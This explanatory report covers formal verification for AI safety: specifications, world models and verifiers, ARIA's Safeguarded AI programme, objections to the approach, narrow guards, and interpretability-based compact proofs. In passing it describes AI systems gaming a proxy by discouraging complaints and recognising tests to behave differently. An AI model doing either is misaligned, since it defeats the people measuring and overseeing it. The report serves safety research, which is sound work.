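*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a model of the world that links the chatbot's words to their consequences. Even then, people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm.

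A specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then not have to predict the advice's consequences, but it would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its internal numerical values. A ban on deception has the same problem, because whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake depends on what the speaker believes.

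Developers can use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints from users. But a system that optimises the substitute may do so without avoiding harm, for example by discouraging complaints. Developers can also learn the specification from human choices, but different specifications can fit the same choices. If someone always picks tea over coffee, their choices do not show how much they prefer tea, or whether they would accept a small risk to get it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that for most kinds of data this ambiguity remains even with an unlimited amount.

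Faster hardware does not help with any of this, because a verifier has nothing to compute until somebody supplies a formula.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs to become the standard for powerful AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary of the proposal, engineers would start with simple parts, such as sensors and processors, that are proven to meet their specifications and to reveal tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems with proofs of their own. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs that existing tools can verify.

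Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification.** A formula for which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A program that proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

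The one-line verification problem from the start of this report then becomes

for all x in X and all w in M(x, f(x)), ψ(w)

where M(x, f(x)) is the set of outcomes that the world model allows when the system responds to x with f(x). Closed-loop verification of controllers already has this form, with the equations of motion as the world model.

The outcomes can include human behaviour. The model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier has to check every case. This is safer than relying on one prediction of what the person will do, but a long list makes the property harder to prove and more likely to be false.

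The main argument for the approach is that testing can miss failures. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but people found ways around its safeguards within a day. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. That history supports better theory more than proof, since engineers estimate a bridge's strength and add a safety margin.

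### What the programmes have delivered

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has put £59 million into these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper", which would let the AI's output through only if it came with a safety guarantee. In April 2025 the agency funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

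ARIA then cancelled its plan for a team dedicated to training specialised AI models and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models had improved faster than expected, which made such a team less valuable. ARIA later also dropped the second phase of physical applications, though the first-phase projects continue. The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, makes cybersecurity the first application and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

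The results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* highlights a team working on medicine supply chains, which has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. The cybersecurity work is at an earlier stage. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for it, including about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each for three to six teams that build products. The agency was still accepting proposals in October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

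The agency attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to write specifications. Even so, the programme has moved towards properties that are easier to state. Formal verification also has a better record in software security. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people.

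### Incomplete models of the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof covers only a mathematical model, and that models of the physical world are rough. Engineers used formal verification to check the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

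Claims that depend on biology are harder still to prove. To prove that a machine for making DNA can never produce anything harmful, a verifier would need to predict how any sequence would affect the human body. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the advance in biology required to a thousand years of progress.

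Faster chips would help with simulation, but they would not solve the separate problem of collecting data about the simulation's starting point. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1,400 TB. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion TB, about 68 million times the memory of a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

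(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but ε has to be estimated by measurement or judgement, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans must have one. But a model good enough for planning may be of little use to a verifier, particularly if the model is a large neural network. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors can spread into unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models suited to formal analysis from the start.

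Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. For a model on a remote server, a zero-knowledge proof can now resolve much of this question by showing which weights produced an output. It cannot rule out hidden wiring or a broken sensor in a physical machine, so inspections would still be necessary.

### Guarding a narrow interface

The objections are weaker against narrower claims. A DNA synthesizer could compare every order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any match. Proving that it never makes a listed sequence requires verifying the comparison program and the machine it controls, but not modeling the human body. The guarantee does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that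 work only in certain places or for a limited time.

A guard can also make a neural network safer without a proof about the network. Suppose a network drives a vehicle towards a fixed obstacle, and a simple program takes over and brakes whenever the remaining distance falls to

v²/(2a)

where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the brakes work as assumed and the program reacts instantly, the vehicle stops in time whatever the network does. A real guard needs an extra margin for delays and measurement errors. But the proof is equally short for a network with a hundred weights or a hundred billion, and a faster matrix unit would not make it noticeably easier.

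Other proofs cover the software around a model. In *Secure Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) study the security of the environment in which developers train an AI system. Their rules control permissions and the flow of confidential data, and treat missing or contradictory evidence as grounds for refusal. They proved six security properties of the design and exhaustively checked a small C program up to a fixed limit. The check showed that a trusted tool could misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacked them. Requiring the system to track where each request came from closed this gap.

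Proofs of this kind protect the software more easily than they protect anything outside it. A verifier can prove that a program never opens a network connection. But if the program needs to send messages, proving that none of them triggers an unknown fault in someone else's server would require a formal description of that server.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs, which removes much of the human work of verifying ordinary software. Earlier projects needed scarce specialists, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the program. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent.

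The same approach could connect a verifier's results to the chips that run a network. Fonseca also reports that the company SF-Tensor is describing PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, in the proof language Lean, which would allow proofs that a GPU program is correct. But a complete proof about rounding would also need the exact behaviour of the matrix units, which Nvidia leaves partly unspecified.

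For neural networks, the savings are smaller. If a proof consists of a million subproblems, a checker has to do about a million bound computations, no matter who wrote the proof. AI can help more by finding a shorter proof. Ammann points to learned certificates, such as a neural network trained to act as a Lyapunov function. Finding a good certificate can take a long search, but checking it takes much less computation. Faster accelerators would help with both training and checking.

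As proofs become easier to produce, the specification also becomes more important. Ammann expects that people will have to focus on auditing specifications and assumptions, since a correct proof of the wrong property is useless. AI can help with this too, for example by finding a case where two draft specifications give different answers. A person can then decide which answer is right, which is easier than judging two long formulas. But people may disagree about the answer when the specification concerns harm or deception.

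### How understanding a network shortens a proof

Another way to shorten a proof is to work out how the network does its task. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote a Python program that did the same task. A formal proof showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof covers the program, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the program instead of the network.

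Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out a task, to prove lower limits on each model's accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The specification was easy to write because arithmetic defines the right answer.

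The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the models work. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the others are all 35, the 40 gets about 99.4% of the weight.

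One shorter proof therefore checks only simplified sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model passes a strict test on every simplified sequence that can be built from a longer list's numbers, it must also be right on that list. There are at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of these three numbers. A still shorter proof replaces some of these checks with general limits on the model's matrices. The table shows the average results, with operation counts rounded to a power of 2 and then converted.

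| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| General limits on the matrices | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of averages | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses an understanding of the model to avoid checking every sequence, as the first does. It needs about four million times fewer operations, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. At the peak 32-bit rate of a Rubin GPU, checking every sequence takes about a third of a second. For sequences of ten numbers, the exhaustive check would take about 1,900 years, while the second proof would still take less than a microsecond, though its limit on accuracy might be looser. A faster chip makes the exhaustive proof practical for only slightly longer sequences.

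The shortest proofs lose accuracy because they have to assume that any part of the model left unexplained has the worst possible effect. If 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 1, although independent random errors would typically add up to only about 0.1. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound from one part of the model to the next, much as intervals widen from layer to layer in IBP.

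Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations tended to give tighter limits. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats these proofs as tests of explanations. An explanation that is wrong or leaves out something important gives a loose limit.

The models that Gross and colleagues studied have only one layer, and even for these, the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the models achieved. A large language model has dozens of layers in which unexplained errors can compound, and a compact proof needs numerical limits on everything that its explanation of the model leaves out. Faster hardware could test more candidate explanations and compute tighter limits on the remaining errors, but researchers would still have to find an explanation that covers nearly all of the model.
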